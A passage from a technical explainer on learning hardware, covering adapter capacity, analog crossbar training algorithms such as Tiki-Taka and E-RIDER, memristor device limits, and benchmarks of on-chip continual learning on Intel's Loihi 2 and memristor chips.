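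At 2 bits per weight, the 80-million-weight adapter in the example could hold 20 MB of information. If a user's writing contained 4 bits of new information per token, that would be enough for 40 million tokens, or 10,000 a day for 11 years. This is an optimistic upper limit because Tan and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same sequences, whereas a user's data arrives over time. Still, the adapter's capacity is unlikely to be the first limit reached.

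Adapters can also learn as well as full training when they have enough capacity. Thinking Machines Lab found that they matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets when applied to all layers, especially the MLPs, but learned less efficiently on larger ones. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. The rewards in one mathematics run supplied at most about one bit for each of roughly 320,000 attempts, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights.

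*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, even when the resulting models score equally.

What a model learns also depends on the type of feedback. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in training data. Supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, stored 92% of the secret information. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely if ever produced the secrets itself and so had little or no chance to be rewarded for them. Accepted and rejected suggestions could therefore teach a private model a user's habits, but would be a poor way to teach it facts about the user.

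Most users also provide too little data to train a large adapter well. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared private adapters of 4.19 million weights with a system that learns shared components from many users and adjusts only eight numbers for each new one. The shared system did better on all 12 measures, across six tasks such as predicting a user's ratings. It also did better than retrieving the user's past text. Eight numbers can't store much of what someone has said, but they were enough to capture preferences that many users share.

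The price of hardware limits how many users can have a full private copy of the model. Private adapters need only moderately more memory traffic than a shared model, and conventional servers can already train and serve them. The harder problem is getting a private model to improve from a small, uneven stream of one person's data without forgetting what it already knows. None of these serving tests followed individual users' adapters through months of updates, so it isn't yet clear how well the adapters would learn over that time.

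## How does an in-memory computer change its weights, and why is that difficult?

On a GPU, a weight is a number in memory, and an update replaces it with exactly the new number. In a crossbar, a weight is a physical property of tiny devices where two wires cross. The machine doesn't have to fetch the weight, which removes the memory traffic that makes single-token updates wasteful on a GPU. But changing the weight means altering the material of a device, which responds less predictably than digital memory.

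### Multiplying with currents

Each device in a crossbar joins one column wire to one row wire. Its conductance G is a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across the device produces a current GV. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a wire add up. If the machine applies a voltage Vⱼ to every column at once, the current leaving row i is therefore

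Iᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Vⱼ

The total current on a row is one entry in the product of a matrix and a vector. For example, if a row has two devices with conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens, and their columns are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the devices pass 4 and 5 microamps and the row carries 9. All the rows produce their sums at the same time.

Conductance can't be negative, so a weight that may be positive or negative needs two devices:

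w = K(G⁺ − G⁻)

K is a fixed scale factor. In some designs both conductances change during learning, while in others one of them is a fixed reference.

Circuits at the edges of the array turn digital inputs into voltage pulses and turn the output currents back into numbers. These circuits can take up more space than the array. *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) describes a design with a pair of stacked arrays, each 4,096 by 4,096, with an area of 2.68 square millimetres. Giving every column its own output converter would have taken 104 square millimetres, so the design shares each converter among 64 columns.

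A crossbar can also run a model that a GPU has trained. To load the weights, the machine pulses a device, reads its conductance, and repeats until the conductance is close enough to the target. Ielmini and Pedretti (2020), in *Device and Circuit Architectures for In-Memory Computing*, note that this program-and-verify method can take considerable time and energy, which is tolerable if the weights rarely change. The method is poorly suited to frequent learning. A 4,096-by-4,096 array has 16.8 million crossings, and visiting them one at a time would take 17 milliseconds even at one nanosecond each.

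### Changing a whole array at once

Gokmen and Vlasov proposed a way to update every device in parallel. The gradient for a weight is still δᵢ × aⱼ, the error signal for its row times the activation on its column, so 8,192 numbers, one for each row and column, determine all 16.8 million changes. The array only has to multiply each row's number by each column's, which it can do by detecting coincident signals.

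Each column sends a random train of short pulses, and the probability of a pulse in each time slot is proportional to aⱼ. Each row does the same for δᵢ. A single pulse has half the voltage needed to change a device, so a device changes only when pulses arrive on both of its wires in the same slot. If the column pulses in 50% of the slots and the row in 40%, both pulse in about 20% of them, so the device takes two small steps on average over ten slots.

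In simulations of a network that recognises handwritten digits, ten slots were enough to match training with exact multiplication, which gave an error of about 2%. The method works only if devices barely respond to half the voltage. Training succeeded when a half-voltage pulse had less than a tenth of the effect of a full one, but failed when the response was proportional to voltage.

Gokmen and Vlasov estimated that updating the whole array would take 20 nanoseconds, with ten one-nanosecond slots for upward changes and ten for downward ones. On the GPU in the earlier example, an Adam update to the same number of weights takes about 60 microseconds, or 3,000 times as long. This comparison favors the crossbar, because its figure is a design estimate and assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam. The gap is also this large only when learning from one token at a time. The crossbar makes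 a separate update for every token, so a thousand tokens take 20 microseconds, while the GPU still needs only one 60-microsecond Adam update. Batching examples would save the crossbar little time, so in principle it is well suited to learning from each example as it arrives, which is the kind of learning conventional machines do worst.

Gokmen and Vlasov also worked out how good the devices would have to be. In simulation, they made one property worse at a time until the network's error rose by 0.3 percentage points. The network tolerated random variation in step size of up to 150% of the average. But it needed devices with at least 600 steps between their lowest and highest conductance, and upward and downward steps had to match within 5%. The matching requirement is stricter because a consistent mismatch doesn't average out over many updates the way random errors do.

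### Which kind of memory?

Engineers can build in-memory computers from several kinds of memory:

- SRAM stores a bit in a small circuit of transistors that can rest in either of two states.
- Resistive memory has a thin conducting filament through an insulating layer. Pulses build up the filament or partly dissolve it.
- Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a crystalline form, which conducts well, and a disordered form, which conducts badly.
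- Magnetic memory has two magnetic layers and conducts better when their magnetisation points the same way.
- Electrochemical memory has a third terminal that pushes ions into or out of a channel, which changes the channel's conductance.

The table combines figures from two surveys, *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) and *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025), with Mannocci and colleagues' range for resistive memory. The retention figures come from *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026), and *Neuromorphic Spintronics* (2024) describes SRAM's dependence on power.

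| Memory | Energy per write | Endurance (writes) | Lifetime at one write per second | Retention without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Under 0.1 to 1.4 nJ | 10¹⁶ or more | Over 300 million years | None |
| Magnetic | 0.1 to 1 nJ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | Over 30,000 years | Over 10 years |
| Phase-change | 2 to 13 nJ | 10⁷ to 10¹² | 4 months to over 30,000 years | Over 10 years |
| Resistive | About 2 nJ | 10⁵ to 10⁸ | 28 hours to 3 years | Over 10 years for most types |

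The ranges are wide because devices differ and the surveys draw on different measurements, so the order of the rows is more reliable than any single number. Taken at face value, the energy figures are discouraging for learning in resistive memory. The memory traffic for an Adam update on a GPU uses about 1.5 nanojoules (1,500 picojoules) per weight at the rate for HBM4, so overwriting a resistive device at 2 nanojoules would save no energy.

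But these surveys describe memory for ordinary data, where a write completely replaces the old contents. A learning pulse changes the conductance only slightly, so it can use much less energy. It may also cause less wear, and Gokmen and Vlasov point out that a learning device needs high endurance only for small changes.

A memory for analog weights must be adjustable in small steps as well as durable. SRAM and magnetic cells normally have two stable states, so a weight needs several cells and can't change gradually. The conductance of a phase-change device can rise in small steps, but one reset pulse sends it all the way back down. Using a pair of devices for each weight allows small changes in both directions, because raising the conductance of one device increases the weight and raising the other's decreases it. Both devices eventually reach the top of their range, and the machine has to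 stop and reset them.

Resistive devices can raise or lower their conductance gradually, but most have few usable levels. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical number at about 16 levels (4 bits), while accurate training usually needs at least 256 (8 bits).

Electrochemical devices come closest to what Gokmen and Vlasov asked for. They can have thousands of levels, and Ielmini and Pedretti describe a lithium-based version in which each pulse changes the conductance by a nearly fixed amount. Neither survey's table includes them, so their energy and endurance are harder to compare with the others. Lithium versions can leak through the third terminal unless each has an extra component to prevent it. Li and colleagues also list unstable materials and poor compatibility with standard chip manufacturing as obstacles.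 Much research on analog training therefore tries to make do with resistive devices.

### How uneven steps erase a weight

A resistive device near the top of its range has little room left to rise, so an upward pulse changes it less than a downward pulse does. Near the bottom, the opposite is true. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, analyse how this affects learning. In the simplest version of their model, a weight w can range from −τ to τ, and Δ is the size of a step at zero:

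upward step = Δ(1 − w/τ)

downward step = Δ(1 + w/τ)

The steps are equal only at w = 0, the symmetric point. Anywhere else, an upward pulse and a downward pulse don't cancel. Ignoring the tiny change in w between the two pulses, the pair shifts the weight by

Δ(1 − w/τ) − Δ(1 + w/τ) = −2Δw/τ

Suppose Δ is 0.001 and τ is 1. A weight of 0.5 goes up by 0.0005 and down by 0.0015, so it loses 0.001. Each further pair removes 0.2% of what is left. After a thousand balanced pairs the weight is

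0.5 × 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07

When a weight reaches its best value, the average gradient is zero, but individual training examples keep pushing the weight up and down by nearly equal amounts. These pushes cancel on a GPU, but in a crossbar, where they are applied as pulses, they pull the weight towards the symmetric point, so noise alone can erase stored knowledge.

Wu and colleagues call ordinary gradient descent on these devices Analog SGD. They show that, for a single weight, it in effect minimises

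L(w) + (Σ/2τ)w²

where Σ is the average size of the noise in the gradient. The second term acts as a penalty on large weights. If the loss near the best value w* is ½h(w − w*)², where h sets how steeply the loss rises, the weight settles at

w = hw* / (h + Σ/τ)

When h is four times Σ/τ, the weight ends up at 80% of its best value. When the loss on the current examples no longer depends on the weight, h is zero and the weight ends up at zero.

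This adds a physical cause of forgetting to the algorithmic one. New examples that still use an old skill keep correcting its weights. If new examples don't use the skill but still send noisy pulses to its devices, the weights decay. A device whose row or column is inactive gets no coincident pulses and avoids this decay, so the damage depends on how much the old and new tasks overlap.

The loss in accuracy can be large. *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (Gokmen and Haensch, 2020) reports simulations in which uneven steps raised a digit-recognition network's error from 2% to about 15%. Wu and colleagues simulated fine-tuning ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on a task with 100 classes. It reached 81.1% accuracy with digital training and 69.0% with Analog SGD.

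### A second array that forgets on purpose

Gokmen and Haensch introduced an algorithm called Tiki-Taka that puts the drift to use. It splits each weight matrix between two arrays:

W = γA + C

Here γ is a fixed number that sets how much A contributes. Before training, the machine sends alternating upward and downward pulses to all the devices in A, which drives each one to its symmetric point, the conductance at which its upward and downward steps match. It then copies that conductance to the device's fixed reference, so that the device reads as zero at that point.

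Training then repeats three operations:

1. The machine runs the forward and backward passes with the combined matrix W.
2. It applies the parallel pulse update to A only.
3. After a set number of updates, it reads one column of A and changes the same column of C in proportion. It works through the columns in turn.

When the gradients are only noise, A drifts to zero, which is the right value because there is nothing to learn. When the gradients consistently point one way, they hold A away from zero, and its sign gives the direction C should move. C receives far fewer pulses than A, so it drifts slowly. Once C reaches good weights, the gradients average to zero, A returns to zero and C stops changing.

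In simulation, Tiki-Taka brought the digit network's error back to about 2%. In Wu and colleagues' 100-class test, it reached 76.2% accuracy, recovering more than half of what Analog SGD had lost. It requires more hardware, because A and C each need two devices per weight.

### When the correction fails

Tiki-Taka depends on A reading as zero at its symmetric point. If the reference is wrong, noise drives A to a nonzero value, and the machine keeps adding this error to C. Wu and colleagues tested this by multiplying upward steps by 1 + c and downward steps by 1 − c, which moves the symmetric point from 0 to cτ. As they increased c from 0.1 to 0.3, Tiki-Taka became much less accurate and eventually did worse than Analog SGD.

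Finding the symmetric point precisely takes many pulses. In *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a resistive array with a step size of 0.001 and needed more than 2,000 pulses to estimate the average symmetric point to within 1%. They also proved that the number of pulses needed is inversely proportional to the step size. Devices with finer steps can store weights more precisely but take longer to calibrate, a trade-off Xiao and colleagues call the device dilemma.

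Their alternative, E-RIDER, estimates the symmetric point during training. At random moments it reverses the sign of the gradients it sends to the array, then corrects for this when it reads the result. The learning signal in the array therefore keeps changing sign, but the drift doesn't, so a running average cancels most of the signal and leaves the drift.

Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on a digit-recognition network with only four or five levels per device. With small errors in the reference values, a later version of Tiki-Taka reached 90.3% accuracy and E-RIDER reached 95.5%. With large errors, that version of Tiki-Taka fell to 61.5%, while E-RIDER still reached 94.8%. But E-RIDER keeps its running average in digital memory, so it needs some of the separate storage that in-memory computing is meant to avoid.

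Tiki-Taka can also fail with too few levels. Li and colleagues found that training did not converge with 20 or fewer. They fixed this by adding more arrays, each with a smaller scale factor, so that each one corrects the error left by those before it, rather like adding decimal places. Two 16-level arrays, with the second scaled to a sixteenth of the first, can represent 256 values.

Better devices would also help. Stecconi, Bragaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Analog Resistive Switching Devices for Training Deep Neural Networks*, made a resistive device specifically for Tiki-Taka, with more than 30 levels and a symmetric point only 5% from the centre of its range. Phase-change devices are unsuitable because they have no symmetric point in the middle of their range.

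The larger tests are still simulations. Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025) used another sign-reversing version of Tiki-Taka to fine-tune an image model with 26.6 million weights in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*. The results came within about 2% of digital fine-tuning, but the tasks had only two or five classes, and the gap was wider on the harder task. These results suggest that algorithms can correct much of the unevenness, at least in models far smaller than today's language models.

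### Backward passes and drifting weights

A crossbar can run the backward pass with the same devices it uses for the forward pass. The machine applies the error signals to the rows and reads the columns, which multiplies by the transposed matrix. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* describes this as simply changing the input and output directions at the edges of the array. The edges then need circuits that can both send and receive signals, which complicates the chip.

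A crossbar avoids moving weights between memory and processor, but the machine still has to store activations for the backward pass, as a GPU does. *Analog AI*, in the documentation for IBM's analog training simulator aihwkit, places this storage at the edge of each array, where separate circuits also calculate each layer's nonlinear function.

Analog weights can also change when nobody is training them. In phase-change memory, the disordered material slowly relaxes and its resistance rises. In resistive memory, the resistance can jump at random. A device that retains ordinary data for ten years may not hold an analog weight that long, because a drift too small to turn a 0 into a 1 can still move a 16-level device to the next level.

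### Learning with forward passes only

*Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on real devices that tackled several of these problems together. The researchers trained small networks to distinguish brown bears, sloth bears, polar bears and giant pandas. A conventional network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, turned each picture into 512 numbers, and the researchers kept 32 of them. A new two-layer network, with its weights stored in up to 8,064 resistive devices, learned to classify the pictures from those 32 numbers.

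The system used only pulses of less than one volt that partly dissolve the filament, so every pulse normally lowers a device's conductance. To lower a weight, the system pulses the G⁺ device, and to raise it, the G⁻ device. Both changes therefore rely on the same physical process, although the two devices in a pair may still respond differently. Noise also uses up the conductance range, because pulses that cancel out in the weight still lower both conductances.

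The system limits this by ignoring any gradient below a threshold and sending exactly one pulse for any other gradient, regardless of its size. It never checks whether the device has reached a particular conductance.

To avoid the backward pass, Renaudineau and colleagues used two versions of Forward-Forward, a method from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each layer has its own measure of "goodness", the sum of the squares of its outputs:

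g = Σ hᵢ²

In the supervised version, the first layer processes each picture twice, once with the correct label and once with a wrong one. Training raises the goodness for the correct pair and lowers it for the wrong pair. Each weight's update depends only on the activity on either side of it and a number calculated for the whole layer. The second layer has a group of neurons for each kind of bear, and training makes the correct group more active.

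The competitive version uses these groups in both layers and needs only one forward pass per picture. In its first layer, the researchers trained the correct group to be less active instead of more active, because this required fewer pulses from the layer that trained first.

| Method | Average accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|
| Supervised Forward-Forward | 89.5% |
| Competitive version | 89.6% |
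| Backpropagation on the same devices | 90.0% |
| Ordinary software training | About 93.8% |

The three hardware results differ by less than the variation between runs. The test set had about 540 pictures, so half a percentage point is about three pictures. Avoiding the backward pass apparently lowered accuracy only slightly on this task, while using imperfect devices lowered it by about four points. The researchers also had to train one layer at a time, because training both together worsened the effects of device noise.

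For the two-layer networks, a computer read all the conductances, did the multiplications, calculated the gradients and chose which devices to pulse. The chip stored the weights and applied the pulses. In a separate test on a smaller chip, the crossbar did the multiplications for a one-layer network, but software still calculated the gradients. That network averaged 69.5%, compared with 93.3% for an equivalent network trained in software. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn with these pulses, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete chip that learns by itself.

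The reported 460-fold energy saving comes from the smaller chip, which has newer devices. A pulse on that chip used 0.84 picojoules, compared with 387 picojoules for a program-and-verify update in earlier work. On the larger array that ran the two-layer training, a pulse used 35 picojoules, about 11 times less than program-and-verify.

Renaudineau and colleagues also estimate that learning would use 46% more energy than inference alone, assuming the newer devices and much more efficient reading circuits. In the laboratory, the pulses for a competitive training run used 251 microjoules, while reading the array with slow test equipment would have used about 21 millijoules, more than 80 times as much. Measurements of complete learning chips better indicate how much energy such a system would use in practice.

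The weights were fairly stable. The researchers set 3,456 devices to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens and left them unpowered at room temperature. After 90 days, 90.7% had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens. A network trained with backpropagation lost about three percentage points of accuracy after one month and was no worse after three months. One trained with the competitive method showed no loss over two months, perhaps because its computation was spread across more neurons. The accuracy tests used one circuit for each method.

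### How long the devices last

In the endurance test, Renaudineau and colleagues sent 1.5 million low-voltage pulses to each of four devices. At one pulse per second, that would take about 17 days. The devices still responded gradually at the end, so the test did not reach their point of failure. But testing four devices gives little idea of how soon the weakest of several thousand would fail.

The number of pulses a device receives depends on the learning rule. If only one update in a hundred exceeds the threshold for a device, the tested limit of 1.5 million pulses covers almost five years of updates at one per second. Training on the bear pictures took at most about 1,000 pulses per device, so a system could repeat it about 1,500 times within that limit, or once a day for four years. Wear is therefore a serious constraint on a device that changes constantly, but much less so on one that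 learns a new task occasionally.

Running out of conductance range is a more immediate problem. After every 5,000 pulses, the researchers used stronger pulses to rebuild the filament and return the device to high conductance. At one pulse per second, this would happen every 83 minutes. Rebuilding a filament erases the value it held, so a system that learned continuously would have to save the weight elsewhere and write it back afterwards.

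Other designs learn in a memory that is easier to rewrite, such as SRAM, and periodically transfer the weights to memristors. That memory keeps the small changes, as a 32-bit master copy does in GPU training. This uses fewer pulses, but Renaudineau and colleagues note that it needs considerable extra memory.

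## Do chips that learn in place outperform conventional ones?

On small networks, a chip that updates weights where it stores them can use far less energy than a conventional processor. Its speed gains are smaller, and its results are no more accurate. The most careful comparison so far used Loihi 2, the second version of Intel's neuromorphic research chip. Each core keeps its weights in SRAM, beside the circuits that use and update them.

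Researchers had already trained the first Loihi to recognise smells, objects and gestures, but they hadn't compared it with the continual-learning methods that run on small conventional computers. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares Loihi 2 with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The Jetson has a six-core CPU, a GPU and 8 GB of memory. The researchers measured one complete learning step on each machine, in which the system makes a prediction about one example, receives the right answer and updates its weights before the next example arrives.

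Intel funded the work, but the comparison was fair to the conventional methods. For one of them, the researchers replaced a slow matrix calculation with a faster equivalent, which cut its time on the GPU from 23.8 to 2.15 milliseconds.

### Learning by storing prototypes

The task was to recognise objects in video. A frozen feature extractor turns each frame into a vector of 1,280 numbers. The learning part of the system stores prototypes, which are example vectors for each class of object. A class can have several prototypes, so a mug might have one for its side view and another for the view from above.

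For each frame, the method works as follows:

1. It scales the frame's vector x to length 1 and calculates its similarity to every prototype w, which is y = w·x. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
2. The most similar prototype wins, and its class becomes the prediction.
3. If no prototype is similar enough, the system stores x as a new one.
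4. Otherwise, it moves the winner towards x if the prediction was right and away from x if it was wrong.

Only one prototype changes at a time, so learning a new object leaves the others unchanged. Each prototype also changes less as it makes more correct predictions. Its learning rate α is 1/g, where g starts at 1, rises by 0.5 after a correct prediction and falls by 0.5 after a wrong one, but never below 1. If a prototype's first ten predictions are correct, its learning rate falls to 1/6.

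An earlier version of this method added αx to the winning prototype and then rescaled the result to length 1. Rescaling requires the length of the whole vector, and therefore information from all 1,280 connections, but Loihi 2's learning circuits can use only what is available at each connection. The new rule avoids the rescaling:

w ← w + α(rx − |r|yw)

Here r is +1 for a correct prediction, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for every prototype that didn't win. The prototype has already calculated y to make the prediction, so each connection needs only its own weight and input and a few numbers from its prototype.

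Suppose w is (1, 0), x is (0.8, 0.6) and α is 0.1, so y is 0.8. After a correct prediction, the new prototype is (1, 0.06), which is slightly closer to x in direction and 0.2% too long. Adding αx without correction would have made it 8% too long. A wrong prediction turns the prototype away from x and also shortens it, so it responds more weakly until later correct predictions restore its length.

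The chip also has to find the prototype most similar to the input without a central comparison. On Loihi 2, more similar prototypes spike sooner, and the first spike stops the others from spiking.

In the experiment, however, the chip ran a simpler version of the method, and the full rule ran only in simulation. Because of limits in the current software, the chip wrote each prototype once and never adjusted it. After a wrong prediction, it stored the frame as an extra prototype.

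Hajizada and colleagues report that a write takes the same time and energy in both versions. But the simpler version needs about twice as many prototypes for the same similarity threshold. Gradual adjustment may also work less well on this chip than in ordinary arithmetic, because the smallest possible change to an 8-bit weight is 1/128, and most changes to a prototype are smaller than that once its learning rate has fallen. In simulation, switching the full rule to 8-bit weights lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Rounding causes the same problem when a language model keeps only a 16-bit copy of its weights during reinforcement learning.

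### Forty kinds of object

The videos, recorded to test robot vision, show objects from 40 classes. In the first test, the system received one short clip from each class, one class after another, for a total of 2,400 frames. The second test had 25 rounds, each with one clip per class, or about 60,000 frames in total. The system received every frame once, in order.

Hajizada and colleagues compared the prototype method with three others. The simplest keeps one running average per class, which is also how the wearable chip from Guedes and colleagues learns during the day. Replay stores 800 old examples and trains on 50 of them alongside each new frame. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) combines class averages with a large matrix that records how the 1,280 features vary together.

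| Method and machine | Accuracy after 1 clip per class | Accuracy after 25 | Time per step | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes, Orin CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Prototypes, Orin GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| Class averages, Orin CPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 0.73 ms | 4.84 mJ |
| Class averages, Orin GPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 1.60 ms | 11.02 mJ |
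| Replay, Orin CPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 5.35 ms | 47.47 mJ |
| Replay, Orin GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA, Orin CPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 5.74 ms | 55.04 mJ |
| SLDA, Orin GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

SLDA, running on conventional hardware, was the most accurate system in the longer test. The prototype method lost 3 points of accuracy when it moved from the Orin to Loihi 2. Most of that loss came from a lower similarity threshold, which the researchers used to keep the network on the chip small.

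The first test also measured forgetting, scored as the drop from a class's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all classes. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.65, and a single-layer network with no protection against forgetting scored 0.55. Both lost nearly all their accuracy on many early classes within a few steps. All the continual-learning methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16. Even these drops are partly due to the test getting harder as the number of classes grows.

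On the Orin, changing the method reduced the score from 0.65 to 0.11. Moving the prototype method to Loihi 2 raised it slightly, to 0.13. This is a direct test of whether a chip with local memory cures forgetting, and in this case the chip made almost no difference.

### How much of the gain comes from the chip?

The headline result compares the prototype method on Loihi 2 with Replay on the Orin's GPU, because their accuracy in the longer test was similar. Replay on the Orin took 7.3 times as long per step and used 341 times as much energy. But the two setups differ in learning method as well as hardware.

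When both machines used the prototype method, Loihi 2 was 4.2 times faster than the GPU and used 183 times less energy. It was 1.6 times faster than the CPU and used 70 times less energy. This comparison still isn't exact, because the Orin ran the original method with full rescaling and 32-bit numbers.

Results from the Orin's CPU help separate the effect of the method from that of the chip. The prototype method on that CPU ran 4.5 times faster than Replay on the GPU and used 4.8 times less energy. Moving the method from the CPU to Loihi 2 made it another 1.6 times faster and cut its energy use by a further factor of 70. Most of the speed gain therefore came from using a better method on a more suitable conventional processor, while most of the energy saving came from the new chip.

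Idle power accounts for a good part of that saving. The Orin draws about 5.8 watts when idle, which is 88% of the energy measured for the CPU. Subtracting idle power from both machines reduces Loihi 2's advantage to about 30 times over the CPU and 90 times over the GPU. These reduced figures are more relevant to a robot that needs a computer like the Orin switched on anyway, while the figures that include idle power apply if Loihi 2 could replace that computer.

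### Why the GPU was slow

A GPU starts each operation when the CPU sends it a small program to run. Sending the program takes about the same time however large the operation is, and the operations in this test were tiny.

Replay does nearly 100 times as much arithmetic per step as the class-average method, but the slowest method on the GPU took only 1.7 times as long as the fastest, compared with about 11 times on the CPU. Switching to 16-bit numbers, which should help if arithmetic or memory traffic is the bottleneck, didn't make any step on the GPU faster.

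Memory traffic can't explain much of the GPU's delay. In the first test, the prototype method compared each frame with an average of 66 prototypes. At 4 bytes per number, those prototypes hold about 0.34 MB of weights. Even the small processor in the earlier example, with a bandwidth of 50 GB/s, could read that much in 7 microseconds, while the GPU took 1,390 microseconds per step. Loihi 2 does keep memory and processing together, but its speed advantage over the GPU mostly reflects how badly a GPU handles very small jobs, so it is poor evidence that keeping memory and processing apart slows learning.

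Loihi 2 did more than six times as many operations per step as the Orin for the same method. Every input spike went to all 300 places reserved for prototypes, and the learning circuits went through all 384,000 weights. Loihi 2 still finished sooner because it didn't have to wait for a handover and each operation ran next to the memory holding its weight.

The chip's design also caused some unnecessary work. Running the learning circuits once per frame, instead of in each of its 20 time steps, made the whole step 5.6 times faster. Updating only the winning prototype saved no time, because the circuits read every weight before applying the condition that sets most of the changes to zero. Hajizada and colleagues suggest that future chips check this condition first.

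### What the totals leave out

These totals exclude the feature extractor, which ran on a conventional GPU for every method. On the Orin, an efficient 8-bit version of the extractor takes 2.4 milliseconds and 6.7 millijoules per frame, not counting idle power. The prototype step on the same GPU adds 1.39 milliseconds and 1.15 millijoules.

Running only the learning step on Loihi 2 would shorten the whole process from about 3.8 to 2.7 milliseconds and cut its energy use from 7.9 to 6.7 millijoules. The 183-fold energy advantage in that step would therefore save about 15% of the complete system's energy. Compared with learning on the CPU, the saving would be about 6%. Neither these estimates nor the measurements include the time and energy needed to send features from one machine to the other.

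A robot has to run the extractor to recognise anything, whether or not it learns, so this kind of learning adds fairly little overhead on conventional hardware. Hajizada and colleagues argue that learning would take a larger share if more layers had to adapt, and they are probably right. But adapting earlier layers would also need a different learning rule, since this one works only on the final layer and sends no errors back through the network.

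The measured network was also small, with room for 300 prototypes. A software model of the chip, which matched its accuracy to within 0.2 points, needed about 1,300 in the longer test. Reaching 90.0% accuracy would therefore probably take more time and energy per step than the table shows. Every prototype must be able to silence every other, so the number of these connections grows with the square of the number of prototypes, from 90,000 with 300 prototypes to 9 million with 3,000. Hajizada and colleagues propose sending the signals through a central hub instead.

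### Learning on other experimental chips

Loihi 2 can also run a complete learning loop on its own. In *All On-Board*, Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained it to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard reinforcement learning task. The chip ran both the learning and the physics simulation of the cart, so no other computer was needed between one movement and the next.

The system divided the pole's angle into 6 ranges and its speed of rotation into 12, which gives 72 possible situations. For each situation it stored two numbers, Q, which estimate the future reward for pushing the cart left or right. After each push it adjusted the relevant number:

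Q ← Q + α(reward + 0.99 × best Q in the new situation − Q)

If the push leads to a better situation than expected, its Q value rises, and the system becomes more likely to choose it again. Loihi 2 trained as many successful controllers as a CPU did, in half the time and with about a hundredth of the power above idle. But the table of Q values has only 144 numbers, which would fit in the small, fast memory inside almost any CPU, so fetching data from distant memory probably doesn't explain why the CPU needed more time and power.

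Memristor chips have learned on real hardware too, though usually with help from other electronics. *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks* describes an early network that learned in its own memristors but relied on external control electronics, which its designers hadn't optimised for speed or power. In *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) put the memristors and the supporting circuits on one chip, using a design called STELLAR.

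STELLAR's update uses only the signs of a connection's input, output and error to decide which way to move a weight. The chip then sends a pulse without checking the result. *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* (Zhang, Chu and Li, 2024) reports that one array held 78,400 weights trained on a conventional computer, and only a second array of 1,000 weights learned on the chip.

In one test, a small car had to follow a light. A conventional computer trained the car's network on dark scenes, and the chip then adapted the last layer to bright ones. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* reports that learning on the chip raised test accuracy on handwritten digits from 8.4%, roughly chance, to 92.3%. The review also reports that the chip used 1/35 as much energy as a system with a digital accelerator.

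In *An 8Mb Learning-Aware RRAM Compute-in-Memory Accelerator for Embodied Self-Supervised Learning*, Yan, Zhan and colleagues describe a larger resistive-memory chip that learned on a four-legged robot. The robot uses camera images to judge which ground it can cross, and its own sensors supply the training signal, so nobody has to label the images. When the robot moved outdoors, its accuracy dipped and then recovered as the chip's weights changed. Its accuracy was higher still when it returned to a place it had already learned.

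The chip sets each device with a pulse that stops automatically near the target, then makes the final adjustment with weaker pulses, which gives 256 levels. About 5% of the weights receive most of the updates, and without protection the busiest device took 26,000 writes, nearly 30 times the average. To spread out the wear, the chip counts writes and periodically swaps heavily used rows and columns with lightly used ones. In a simulation, this extended the expected lifetime from about 0.3 to 3.5 years.

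Yan and colleagues report that their system is 347 times more energy-efficient than a GPU, with 8.7 times less delay. They don't name the GPU or say where the system calculates its gradients, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from learning in place. The Loihi 2 results suggest caution, because a GPU running a small network one example at a time is easy to outperform.

### Designs that exist mainly in simulation

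*M2RU* (Zyarah and Kudithipudi, 2026) describes a simulated memristor circuit for continual learning. The circuit runs a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one piece at a time and carries information forward. To reduce forgetting, it stores old examples at 4 bits per number and trains on them again. It also avoids part of the backward pass by sending the output error to the earlier layer through fixed random weights.

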